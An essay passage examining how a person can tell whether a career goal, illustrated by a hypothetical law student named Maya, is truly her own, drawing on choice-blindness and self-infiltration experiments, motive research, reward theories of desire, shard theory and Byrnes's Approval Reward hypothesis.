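Some of the explanations could not have been true, such as when someone said they had picked a woman for her dark hair but had originally picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones.

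The experiment shows that Maya's confidence and fluency when she talks about her plans are poor evidence that her explanation is correct. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which people make up most of their explanations. That goes well beyond the evidence, because people could fail to notice a false explanation even if most of their explanations were true.

People can do better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of those cases. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. The result could also have a simpler explanation. Describing a choice in detail probably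 helps people remember the face, and they can notice the switch without knowing what attracted them to it. Still, a careful interview might help Maya, as long as the interviewer doesn't suggest the answers.

Some people may notice the switch and say nothing. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants were given hints about how competent the experimenter was. They reported the switch more often when the experimenter seemed less competent. There is also evidence from 2025 that people's pupils widen on switched trials whether or not they report a switch. So part of what looks like ignorance of one's own choices may be reluctance to contradict someone who seems to know better. Similarly, if Maya's mother says, "You always wanted to be a lawyer," Maya may have doubts that she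 doesn't mention.

A mistaken belief about a past choice can also outlast the conversation. In experiments by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom with faces and abstract patterns, participants often later remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse mistake, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action. This changed their later preferences. If beliefs about one's choices can shape preferences in this way, believing the false statement "you chose this yourself" might help give Maya a real liking for law. However, nobody has shown this for a career, and a preference between photographs is much easier to change.

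### Mistaking an assigned task for a chosen one

In 1994, Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén devised an experiment that comes closer to Maya's situation, because it tests whether people mistake someone else's goal for their own. *Self-Infiltration vs. Self-Compatibility Checking in Dealing with Unattractive Tasks* (Kazén, Baumann and Kuhl, 2003) describes the procedure. Participants imagined a working day in an office. They chose a third of the tasks on a list to do later, the experimenter, acting as their boss, assigned them another third, and nobody selected the rest. In a surprise memory test, participants then had to say how each task had been selected.

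People forget which tasks they chose and guess, so some false claims to have chosen a task are inevitable. The researchers therefore compared how often participants wrongly said they had chosen tasks that the boss had assigned with how often they said this about tasks that nobody had selected. If they made the mistake more often about assigned tasks, the researchers called it self-infiltration. The effect appeared in people whom Kuhl calls state-oriented, who have trouble shaking off bad feelings after a setback, but not in action-oriented people, who recover more easily.

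That experiment left open whether participants had simply liked some of the assigned tasks and adopted them willingly. Baumann and Kuhl (2003), in *Self-Infiltration*, tried to rule this out. They have in mind someone very like Maya, a law student who would have loved to be a musician but has confused her parents' expectations with her own wishes. She is academically gifted, but her studies take far more effort than they should, and unwanted thoughts trouble her. Their first study, with 63 university students, went as follows:

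1. The participant rates her mood and fills in a questionnaire about how she reacts to setbacks.
2. She rates how attractive she finds 48 office tasks, such as sealing letters, from −9 to +9.
3. She chooses three tasks from each list of six to carry out later, even if she likes none of them.
4. The experimenter, as her boss, assigns her 24 tasks, half of which she has already chosen. She reads all 48 aloud and presses a key to show whether the boss assigned each one.
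5. She spends about 15 minutes on another questionnaire.
6. Without warning, she sees all 48 tasks again and says which ones she chose. In a separate round, she says which ones the boss assigned.

This procedure produces 12 tasks that only the boss selected and 12 that nobody selected. Half of each group had been rated relatively unattractive by the participant. Baumann and Kuhl made their prediction only about the unattractive tasks, because someone who falsely remembers choosing an attractive task may have been glad to take it on.

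The first study did not manipulate the students' moods, so a bad mood could have resulted from pursuing other people's goals. To test whether sadness causes the mistake, Baumann and Kuhl ran a second study with 32 people, using only unattractive tasks. Just before the memory test, they randomly assigned participants to watch either a report about a Romanian orphanage or Mr Bean sketches. The table gives the percentage of unattractive tasks that participants falsely claimed to have chosen.

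| Participants | Assigned by the boss | Selected by nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: state-oriented, sadder | 19.2 | 9.0 |
| Study 1: state-oriented, less sad | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| Study 1: action-oriented, sadder | 11.9 | 17.7 |
| Study 1: action-oriented, less sad | 21.2 | 15.7 |
| Study 2: state-oriented, sad film | 28.1 | 14.6 |
| Study 2: state-oriented, comedy | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| Study 2: action-oriented, sad film | 13.5 | 18.8 |
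| Study 2: action-oriented, comedy | 21.9 | 22.9 |

In both studies, state-oriented people in a sad mood were about twice as likely to claim they had chosen a task when it had been assigned to them as when nobody had selected it. The effect was not statistically significant in any other group. Because the second study randomly assigned people to films, it gives some evidence that sadness caused the difference.

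The effect is small when counted in tasks. In the first study, it comes from 13 people, who on average wrongly claimed about 1.2 of six assigned tasks and 0.5 of six unselected ones. In the second, it comes from eight people, who averaged about 3.4 and 1.8 out of 12.

The table also suggests a different interpretation of the second study. Compared with the comedy, the sad film raised state-oriented people's false claims to assigned tasks by only about five percentage points, but it lowered their false claims to unselected tasks by about 16. Sadness may therefore have made them more cautious about claiming tasks in general, but not about those the boss had given them. Baumann and Kuhl argue that sadness cuts people off from a sense of their own needs and wishes, which might be right, but the results can be explained without it.

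Baumann and Kuhl also looked for signs of inner conflict. Before the tasks were due to begin, participants read a text about yoga, then marked any office tasks that had crossed their minds. In the first study, state-oriented people had thought about 8.1 per cent of the unattractive assigned tasks but only 1.1 per cent of the unattractive unselected ones. Baumann and Kuhl take this as a sign that the assigned tasks did not fit the participants' own wishes. But people might also think more about an assigned task simply because they expect to have to do it.

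The three experiments by Kazén and colleagues gave similar results. The researchers also measured how long people took to answer. They expected someone who consults her own preferences to hesitate before correctly saying that she had chosen an unattractive task, because her memory of choosing it conflicts with her feelings about it. Only action-oriented people showed this delay consistently. *Left-Hemispheric Activation and Self-Infiltration* (Baumann, Kuhl and Kazén, 2005) reports two further studies, in which self-infiltration occurred after participants clenched their right hand but not their left. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two halves of the brain.

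Quirin, Kerber and colleagues (2022), in *Not the Master of Your Volitional Mind?*, repeated the memory task with 17 male students in a brain scanner. On average, the men falsely claimed as their own 7.8 of the 24 tasks that a simulated boss had imposed and 7.8 of the 24 that nobody had selected, so the group as a whole showed no self-infiltration. Men who tended to dwell on setbacks made relatively more false claims to imposed tasks, with a correlation of 0.52. With so few participants, the plausible range for that correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.79, or from almost no relationship to a very strong one.

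The opposite mistake was common too. In Baumann and Kuhl's first study, participants said that the boss had assigned 44.6 per cent of the tasks that they alone had chosen. They also said this of 35.4 per cent of the tasks that nobody had selected, so many of these answers were probably guesses. Still, Maya may have mistaken her own goal for her parents', even if her friends assume the reverse. People who have come to dislike a career might find it easier to remember it as their parents' idea.

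None of these experiments tests whether people mistakenly believe that they *want* an assigned task. In the third step, participants had to choose half the tasks on every list, including some that they disliked. They could therefore choose a task they had no wish to do and leave out one they were happy to do. The experiments show that people can be wrong about where a goal came from. Applying this to the law student requires the further assumption that she takes "I chose this" as proof that she wants it.

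Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment on political opinions that shows a much larger mistake of the same kind. Goethals and Reckman asked high school students what they thought about busing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, the students discussed the issue in groups with a student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's shared view. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check it against their earlier answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind.

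These students were right about what they now thought, but they sincerely remembered new opinions, taken from someone else, as old ones. Maya's opinion of partnership could have the same history. If so, her memory of having always admired partners is weak evidence that she formed this opinion herself, but it is not evidence that she doesn't hold it.

### Motives in stories and motives in questionnaires

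Memory tests can't show whether a person's general motives fit the goals she pursues, so psychologists have studied this by comparing what people say about their motives with stories they invent. A participant might see a picture of someone at a desk and write a story about it. Trained coders then count how often her stories mention certain themes, such as doing something well or having influence over others. A motive inferred this way is an implicit motive, while one that the person reports when asked is a self-attributed motive.

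McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued in 1989 that the stories and the questionnaires measure two different kinds of motive. They thought implicit motives draw people towards activities they enjoy for their own sake and show in what people do spontaneously over long periods. Self-attributed motives, in their view, have more influence on deliberate choices, especially when other people's expectations are clear. If they were right, Maya might describe herself as very ambitious and choose a career to match, but have little of the motive that would make the daily work satisfying.

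Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis of studies of the achievement motive fits this picture fairly well. Story measures predicted behaviour best when the task itself offered a challenge, and questionnaires predicted it best when the incentives were social. In 2014, Köllner and Schultheiss pooled the correlations between the two kinds of measure and found an average of only about 0.13, which means we can predict almost nothing about the content of someone's stories from how she describes her motives.

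One reason for the low correlation could be that the story measures are poor. Critics point out that a person's score on one picture often agrees badly with her score on another. Defenders reply that someone who has just written about success may want a change of subject for the next story, so that some inconsistency is to be expected. It is possible to estimate how much this matters. If two measures are unreliable, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

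observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose for illustration that the stories have a reliability of 0.4 and the questionnaires 0.8. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.13 by the square root of their product, about 0.57, gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.23. On these assumptions, unreliability lowers the observed correlation, but most people's self-descriptions would still be a poor guide to their implicit motives. If the stories were much less reliable, the estimate would be higher and the case for two kinds of motive would be weaker.

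Baumann and Kuhl summarise research by Joachim Brunstein, who found that action-oriented people were more committed to goals that fitted their implicit motives, whereas state-oriented people were equally committed to goals that did not fit. In other work, Brunstein and colleagues found that commitment to goals that did not satisfy people's needs was associated with lower emotional well-being. Baumann and Kuhl suggest that self-infiltration may be one reason why implicit and self-attributed motives match so badly.

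That is a reasonable hypothesis, but these findings are correlations, and unhappiness might itself lead people to commit to unsuitable goals. Someone with a poorly fitting goal may also still want it. An implicit motive is a general interest, for example in mastering difficult things. Maya's stories might contain very little achievement imagery even though she wants to be a partner, perhaps for the security. At most, her stories could suggest that she would enjoy the work less than she expects. Whether a lack of enjoyment means a lack of desire depends on which theory of desire is correct.

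### Guilt and status

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which distinguishes goals by how far people pursue them of their own accord. External goals are at one end of the scale, and people pursue them for rewards or to avoid punishment. Maya's goal would be external if she were working to make partner because her parents had promised to buy her a flat when she did. Introjected goals come next. People have taken these over from others and pursue them under the pressure of guilt, shame or pride. Identified goals are further along, and people consider them important in their own right. Quirin and colleagues sum up introjected goals as "I should" and identified goals as "I want".

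Researchers usually place someone on this scale by asking her why she pursues a goal. If she answers that she would otherwise feel ashamed, she has recognised the pressure she is under, so her answer doesn't show a mistake about her motives. Kazén and colleagues distinguish this "informed" introjection from the "misinformed" kind, in which a person no longer knows that the goal came from somebody else. A questionnaire will tend to miss the misinformed kind, because the person sincerely says that she chose the goal. Kuhl's memory test was meant to detect it indirectly.

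The scale doesn't show that introjected goals are unwanted either. Someone who works late to avoid shame may want a promotion as a way to avoid it. When she says "I should", she is describing how her motivation feels, and she may also want the promotion for its own sake.

Introjected goals seem to go with unhappiness. Quirin and colleagues cite research linking low autonomy to lower well-being and symptoms of depression, and meta-analyses that find similar effects in individualist and collectivist societies. State-oriented people can be very efficient at carrying out someone else's plan. Baumann and Kuhl describe a study of diets by Fuhrmann and Kuhl in which such people followed experts' recommendations better than goals they had chosen themselves, partly by being hard on themselves. So Maya's diligence would not be good evidence that the goal is her own.

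Self-determination theory also distinguishes goals by their content. Wealth, fame and an impressive image are extrinsic aspirations, while personal growth and close relationships are intrinsic ones. "Intrinsic" has a different meaning in "intrinsic desire", since a person can want fame for its own sake. Baumann and Kuhl report that Kasser and Ryan linked extrinsic goals to lower well-being. Professional success often includes both kinds of goal, so it matters whether partnership attracts Maya for the title or for the chance to become a better lawyer.

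People who pursue status may really want it, even though getting it doesn't make them happy. Their unhappiness may come first, if insecure people are more likely to seek status, or a cold upbringing may lead to both. Even if seeking status does cause unhappiness, people can want things that are bad for them. *Aspiration Orientations Across Time* (Ferber, 2024) covers people's aspirations at age 11 and again at 50, and includes their parents' involvement at age seven as a possible influence. Following people for so long can help establish which came first, but it can't rule out that something else about a family shaped both the parents' involvement and the child's goals.

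### What parents pass on

Simpkins, Fredricks and Eccles studied parental influence more directly in *The Role of Parents in The Ontogeny of Achievement-related Motivation*, using data on 723 young people over 12 years in sport, music, mathematics and reading. In the model they tested, parents' beliefs about a child affect what the parents do, such as encouraging an activity or buying equipment for it. The parents' behavior affects how able the child thinks she is and how much she values the activity, which affects what she chooses to do as a teenager.

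Parents also respond to their children. A couple may encourage music because their daughter already loves it. To separate the two directions, the researchers used models that relate each person's later beliefs or behaviour to the other person's earlier ones, while taking into account what was already there. In simplified form:

child later = *a* × child earlier + *b* × parent earlier

parent later = *c* × parent earlier + *d* × child earlier

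If *b* is larger than *d*, parents predict changes in their children better than children predict changes in their parents. Simpkins and colleagues found influence in both directions, but parents were the stronger predictors of their children's beliefs. The links were stronger for sport and music than for mathematics and reading. Teenagers' beliefs also predicted their activities better than their activities predicted their beliefs.

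This makes it plausible that Maya's parents helped shape what she values, but also that they talked about law partly because she liked arguing as a child. It doesn't prove causation, because parents and children share genes, neighbourhoods and schools, and a model that follows beliefs over time can't control for all such influences. The families were also 92 per cent European American, so the results may not apply to families with different expectations about careers.

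The outcome Simpkins and colleagues measured was how much teenagers valued mathematics, which isn't the same as how much they wanted to do it. Because such values predicted later activities, they seem to have been more than words the children had learned to repeat. But the study wasn't designed to find exceptions, such as a girl who values mathematics because her father does but never wants to do it.

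### How much bears on a missing desire

The research on parents and the study of students who changed their minds about busing both concern attitudes with a social origin. As far as anyone could tell, the attitudes were real, and the busing students were wrong only about the history of theirs. Self-infiltration is also a mistake about origin, but it is closer to a false belief about what one wants because it involves tasks that people had rated as unattractive. In the experiments with stockings and word pairs, people were wrong about their reasons. In the photograph experiments, they also lost track of which option they had chosen. That is a more serious mistake, but an easy one to make about a stranger's face.

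Only two kinds of evidence bear on whether someone lacks a desire they profess. Both are indirect, and neither shows that a particular person lacks a particular desire. In the snake experiment and others like it, people's statements about their motivation did not match their behavior. The low correlation between story and questionnaire measures suggests that many people who call themselves ambitious lack a certain kind of interest in achievement.

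An experiment that did show this would have to start with people who say they want something and make it easy for them to get it. Researchers would need to record whether people took it, how they felt when they did, and whether they minded when the offer was withdrawn. They could then compare people who claimed the goal because others had praised it with people who had discovered it for themselves. Researchers could do this with hobbies or short courses, but they can't offer people law partnerships, so the best evidence about goals like Maya's will probably still come from observing individuals over a long time.

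## Tracing a goal back to what rewards it

In learning theory, a reward is a signal that makes the thoughts or actions leading up to it more likely to recur. If Maya has worked towards partnership since she was fifteen, something has presumably rewarded her for it. Identifying that reward might help us understand her motives better than her own explanations do, since people often explain their choices wrongly.

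### Desire as what drives learning

According to the reward theory of desire, what a person wants *is* whatever acts as a reward for her. Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that desires determine what will drive a creature's learning. Unlike Dretske, Timothy Schroeder offered this as a complete theory of desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If Maya wants partnership for its own sake, the news that she had made partner would strengthen the habits of thought and action that came just before it, even if the news gave her no pleasure.

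Schroeder later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a learning signal, he becomes more likely to step back at the right moment next time. In that case, the smile acted as a reward, so Juan wanted it. He probably wanted it as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as his partner's approval.

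The argument for the theory treats desire as a natural kind, like water. People could recognise water long before chemists discovered what it was, and they can recognise desires by their effects without knowing what produces those effects. Roughly, Schroeder argues that:

1. Desires are whatever causes the familiar signs of desire, such as action, pleasure and certain kinds of thought and attention.
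2. In human beings, a single structure is the common cause of all these signs, namely the reward system, which releases dopamine.
3. The output of this system is a form of unconscious learning, and pleasure is only one of its effects.
4. So desires are mechanisms of reward-based learning, and could in principle exist without any of the familiar signs.

An obvious objection to Schroeder's conclusion is that nobody learns what "desire" means by hearing about reward-based learning. His theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds, or being moved to do anything about the weather, so long as it could represent sunshine and learn in the right way. Schroeder can reply that discoveries about natural kinds are often surprising. But this reply works only if "desire" refers to the hidden cause of the signs of desire, such as enjoyment and motivation,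 and not to the signs themselves.

On this theory, even the Maya who praises partnership without working for it or feeling anything about it could want it. Her reward system might be organised so that getting partnership would reinforce whatever led to it, although there is no evidence of this yet. But her praise has a simpler explanation. If her parents smiled whenever she spoke well of partnership, their smiles rewarded *speaking well of it*, and she could have learned to do that reliably without partnership itself ever becoming a reward.

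### How rewards change what attracts someone

In a simple version of the learning rule, a value moves by a fixed fraction of the gap between the reward received and the reward expected:

new value = old value + fraction × (reward received − old value)

The old value is the expectation. Suppose the fraction is 0.5, and Maya as a child has no particular interest in talking about becoming a partner. The first two times she mentions it, her parents are delighted, which counts as a reward of 1 each time. The third time, they are busy and say nothing.

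| What happens | Reward received | Reward expected | Gap | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents are delighted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They are delighted again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| They say nothing | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second reward raises the value less than the first because she already half expects it. If her parents went on praising her every time, the value would approach 1 and the gap would approach 0. Their praise would then teach her nothing new, but it would still keep the value up. She might realise how much it mattered only when it stopped.

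How long a pursuit outlasts its reward depends on the fraction of its value lost on each unrewarded occasion. After ten such occasions, a value of 0.75 would fall below 0.001 if the fraction is 0.5, but only to about 0.26 if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the right figure for an ambition, so her parents' praise could explain why Maya still feels drawn to partnership a year after they lost interest.

Learning also shifts the signal earlier. Pober describes an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first the monkeys pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and their dopamine activity rose when they got the juice. Once they had learned the task, their dopamine activity rose when the light came on and not when the juice arrived. Similarly, an email about promotions might excite Maya even though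 nothing rewarding follows it that day, because such emails have come to predict something else.

Pober uses this timing to revise the reward theory. A desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, but her brain can register the reward only once she has it. He therefore identifies desires with states of the system that *predicts* reward. On his version, Maya wants partnership if signs of it raise the amount of reward her brain expects.

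Pober's examples also support the change. The thought of frog legs disgusts Marge, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the chocolate. Its defenders can say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a taste he wrongly expected the bar to have. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer wanted the bar.

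Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this alternative because predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can both represent the same state of affairs, such as sunny weather in Boston tomorrow. The difference is that when the representation doesn't match the world, it makes sense to change a belief but, where possible, to change the world to fit a desire.

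The revised theory suits Maya's case better because, under the original, whether she wants partnership now depends on how her brain would respond to getting it, which she can't find out for years. Both versions distinguish what a person believes will be rewarding from what her reward system expects, an expectation she may notice only as a gut feeling. So Maya could be certain that partnership would be wonderful and still not want it.

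### Wanting without liking

Berridge's experiments with rats suggest that wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain. The Stanford entry adds that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system. Schroeder can accept this, because the reward system can be one normal cause of pleasure without being the only one. A more serious worry, which Pober acknowledges, is that Berridge and others doubt whether the brain structures Schroeder identifies compute reward at all. If they don't, the second step of his argument fails unless it can rely on a different brain structure.

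An addict can want a drug much more than he likes it. In Pober's interpretation of work by Berridge and Terry Robinson, the addict's brain consistently predicts more reward from the drug than he gets. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of the addict's motivation is not desire, and that he is therefore less to blame for acting on it. If Pober is right that the inflated prediction is the desire, their argument fails.

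An ambition might be inflated in the same way. Maya could feel strongly drawn to each promotion, find it a little disappointing, and feel just as drawn to the next. She might still have wanted them all, but her enjoyment would be a poor guide to what keeps her going. Anyone looking for her rewards should therefore also record what she returns to and repeats.

### Credit and context

A reward can strengthen only some of what a person was thinking and doing beforehand, and a process called credit assignment determines which parts. This process is central to shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates her brain's reward centre, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to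 it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This leaves a "shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

If this is right, what Maya calls her ambition may be several such influences, each tied to a setting. At her parents' table, talking about partnership attracts her because it used to please them. Late at the office, she may be drawn to finishing a difficult argument. Asked what she wants, she could then sincerely give one answer on a Sunday and another on a Tuesday, and neither would be her one true answer.

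Critics of shard theory reply that people set explicit goals and plan towards them, as well as accumulating learned responses, and that they sometimes do this in situations unlike any they have met before. This seems correct, and it matters here because Maya has never experienced the partnership she wants. Any account of her ambition has to explain how such a distant goal can motivate her now.

### Byrnes's rule and Approval Reward

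Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on neuroscience and AI safety, proposed a general answer in 2025. He thinks that if a person wants to do something, either reward has regularly followed it within a second or so, and still does, or she is doing it as a means to something she has consciously in mind at the time. In the second case, for example, someone climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater needs no reward on each step because she is thinking of the sweater.

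Maya spends many evenings checking documents without thinking of partnership. If Byrnes's rule is right, partnership can't be what motivates her on those evenings. Something more immediate must be rewarding the work, perhaps the small satisfaction of finishing a page or the thought of seeming diligent. Byrnes bases the rule on his understanding of how the brain learns and offers no experiment to support it. The rule also seems too strict about conscious thought, since a person can think about football the whole way to the airport and still be driving there to catch a plane.

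Byrnes argues that people must find it immediately rewarding to feel liked, because they seldom seek approval with its long-term benefits in mind. He attributes this to an innate reward that he calls Approval Reward. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) says that the reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other and one can see that the other is pleased, and that it generalises to imagining what an absent person would think. Byrnes believes most people receive it thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

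Byrnes gives an example very close to Maya's case. An 18-year-old plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Something has to motivate her now, because she has never been a doctor and so can't be repeating something that rewarded her before, and Byrnes doesn't think she is weighing a reward 15 years away. He claims this motivation is almost always Approval Reward, which she gets when she tells people about her plan or imagines their admiration. Similarly, someone saving for a car is already enjoying his pride in saving, though he may seem to be giving up pleasure now for pleasure later.

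The argument doesn't support "almost always". The student might like chemistry, or be moved by picturing herself treating patients. By Byrnes's own rule, she could also take the class as a means to a career she consciously has in mind. He needs a further reason to think that the career attracts her because of what others would think of it. As evidence, he mentions that when someone takes a highly paid job to give the money away, most people assume she really wants the salary and status. He also says that the practice became more common once a community admired it. That fits his theory, but a community also spreads information and provides company, so its influence need not come from approval.

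Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people regard some of their motives as truly theirs. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire outdoor life, he will tend to see walking as what he really wants and reading as a bad habit, but if they admire learning, he will see reading as what he really wants and blame his restlessness for getting in the way. He may enjoy each activity just as much in either case. Byrnes's explanation is that when people think about themselves, they usually have some idea of how they look to others, so a desire seems better to them when they imagine that people they admire would approve of it. Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse are mostly, though not only, the ones that would impress their friends and idols.

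If he is right, Maya's feeling that she "really" wants partnership, and that going home at six is a mere temptation, is much better evidence of whom she admires than of which option attracts her more. But her ambition need not be a pretence. The pleasure she takes in imagined approval is real and could keep her at her desk for years. Under the proposal that approval moves people only to easy acts, we would expect her to give up sooner.

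This also doesn't mean that she is scheming to be admired. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes distinguishes pride from planning for future approval. Someone who takes pride in his honesty may refuse to deceive a person he admires, even when he is sure the deception would succeed and win him that person's praise. He refuses because he imagines that person disapproving of the plan *now*. Some people will act on such pride even when those they care about most will despise them for it.

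By contrast, Byrnes expects reinforcement learning agents to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it. Without it, he thinks, any desires the agents had about their own desires would only serve what they already wanted.

Much of this is speculative, as Byrnes acknowledges. He calls Approval Reward a hypothesised part of the brain's reward function, and the groups of cells that he thinks produce it are also hypothetical. His evidence is mainly everyday behaviour that the theory would explain. It is therefore best to treat approval as one of several possible rewards behind a particular goal, and to ask what each would predict.

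### Tracing Maya's goal

Reward tracing means asking which rewards first led someone to pursue a goal and which keep them pursuing it now. Maya could start by noting, for two weeks, each moment when something connected with partnership attracts her. Beside each note, she could write what she felt, heard or imagined in the next second or two, and whether she wanted the thing as a means to something else.

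| Moment of pull | What follows at once | End she has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| She tells her mother about a new client | Her mother sounds delighted | None |
| She turns down a dinner invitation to finish a brief | She pictures a senior partner thinking well of her | None |
| She reads that a colleague has made partner | She imagines her own name in the announcement | None |
| She finds a contradiction in a witness's statement | She feels the satisfaction of solving a puzzle | Winning the case |
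| She looks up what partners earn | She feels relieved | Paying off her mortgage |

Other people's approval, real or imagined, follows the first two moments, and perhaps the third. The witness statement seems to be rewarding in itself and has nothing to do with partnership. The salary attracts her as a means to something she is thinking about. She learns more from the log than she would from a single answer to "Why do you want to be a partner?", because the log can reveal rewards that she has never thought of as reasons.

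The entries are still open to more than one interpretation, so her next step is to vary one factor at a time. She might imagine that she becomes a partner but nobody will ever know, with the work and the pay unchanged. She might then imagine having the title and the pay without the work. It would also help to imagine that the firm has already guaranteed her promotion, since some people lose interest in a prize once they can't fail to get it. The possible rewards lead to different predictions:

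| What mainly rewards the pursuit | Nobody would know | The title without the work | Promotion is already certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's approval | Pull drops sharply | Pull remains | Pull remains |
| Pride in the kind of person she is | Pull drops a little | Pull drops if she would feel like a fraud | Pull remains |
| The legal work | Pull remains | Pull drops sharply | Pull remains |
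| Money | Pull remains | Pull remains | Pull remains |
| The suspense of competing | Pull remains | Pull drops if there is nothing left to win | Pull drops sharply |

Suppose Maya rates the pull of partnership at 8 out of 10 as things are, 3 if nobody would know, 7 without the work, and 8 if it were certain. Approval best explains this pattern. The remaining 3 may come from money, which she would get in all three imagined cases. A rating above 8 without the work would have suggested that she dislikes the work and puts up with it for the other rewards.

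Byrnes gives a real example of this kind of comparison in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He first supposed that fear of getting caught kept him honest, but he noticed that he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. He is also hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident he's right, even though he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. He concluded that what matters to him is his self-image as honest and correct. His first explanation was plausible and matched what he pictured, but it didn't fit the other cases.

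Maya should make similar comparisons between real occasions where she can. She has probably done some good work that nobody noticed and been praised for some work that bored her. If she then looked for more of the unnoticed kind and avoided the boring kind, those choices are better evidence than her rating of an imaginary secret partnership.

### What a traced reward leaves open

Even if the trace is accurate and approval has rewarded Maya's ambition from the beginning, she may want partnership for itself and not only as a means to approval. What caused a desire need not be what the desire is for. A child who learned to want its mother's presence because she brought food and dry clothes doesn't want her only for those things.

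Even a reward that a person still receives need not be her aim. A mother feels relief when her sick child improves, and this relief may well reinforce her care, but that doesn't mean she nurses the child in order to feel relieved. On the reward theory, she wants the child's recovery, which acts as the reward, and not the signal that the recovery sets off in her brain. So Maya has to ask whether partnership has itself become a reward for her or still attracts her only because it predicts approval. If the second is true, its pull should gradually weaken once approval stops following it. The imagined cases can't settle this, because a pull built up by twenty years of approval may last for a time after she imagines the approval gone.

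Pride is also a poor guide to where a goal came from. Byrnes describes two routes by which a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the first, people he admires love wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their approval, real or imagined. In the second, he loves the taste, then comes to admire other people who know about wine and takes pride in being like them. Byrnes says he is still hazy about some details of the second route. But if it exists, a trace could find approval in Bob's enjoyment in both cases, even though he took up wine because of other people only in the first. Similarly, Maya may have loved arguing first and come to admire lawyers because of it.

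Credit can also go to the wrong thing. A defender of shard theory gives the example of someone who tests positive for COVID, has to isolate alone, and afterwards feels reluctant to take tests. The test didn't cause the illness, but it came just before the misery. Likewise, if Maya's parents were most affectionate at dinners where they discussed her career, the affection may have strengthened her interest in careers when she really enjoyed the dinners themselves. Tracing her goal would correctly show that talk of partnership attracts her, but would give a misleading idea of what would satisfy her.

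Someone who accepts shard theory has tried to use this flexibility deliberately. When a friend compliments an essay of his, he recalls the careful thinking that went into it, hoping the pleasure will strengthen that thinking instead of a wish for compliments. He admits this is a hunch. But if it works, it complicates tracing, because Maya's idea of why something felt good could affect what the good feeling reinforces. For example, if she tells herself every day that she only wants approval, that might become more true.

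The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) raises a different difficulty, which is that people can produce rewards for themselves. A solitaire player wins nothing, but she comes to care how the cards fall, and caring makes each turn exciting. She can't excite herself at will, because the excitement depends on an appetite that runs out if she indulges it too freely. She needs events that are rare or surprising enough to mark when she may indulge that appetite, and if she cheats, she stops caring about the game.

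Ainslie thinks steps towards distant goals serve this purpose very well. Like Byrnes, he doubts that distant rewards could motivate anyone by themselves. On a common formula, the present value of a reward is its full value divided by (1 + *k* × delay), where *k* measures impatience. Ainslie cites experiments in which students chose immediate relief from noise over much longer relief that would start tens of seconds later. If a delay of one minute halves the value of comfort, comfort ten years away keeps only about a five-millionth of its value. People are much more patient than this about careers, so Ainslie infers that they must get another reward along the way. For Maya, every good review and every rival's resignation could be like a turn of the cards. Partnership would make the game feel serious, but the game would supply most of the reward.

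Ainslie also thinks people have an incentive not to notice this. The steps are exciting only as long as they seem to lead somewhere worthwhile, so a player who admitted she was playing for excitement would spoil it. He describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which students could hand in some paperwork either nearby or at a place 15 minutes' walk away, and received a chocolate either way. Most of them walked only if the distant place offered a different kind of chocolate, although students valued the two kinds equally. Those who walked reported feeling happier than those who stayed and waited. Ainslie takes this to show that people want a reason to be busy and will accept a weak one. But the students chose whether to walk, so the walkers may have been more cheerful to begin with.

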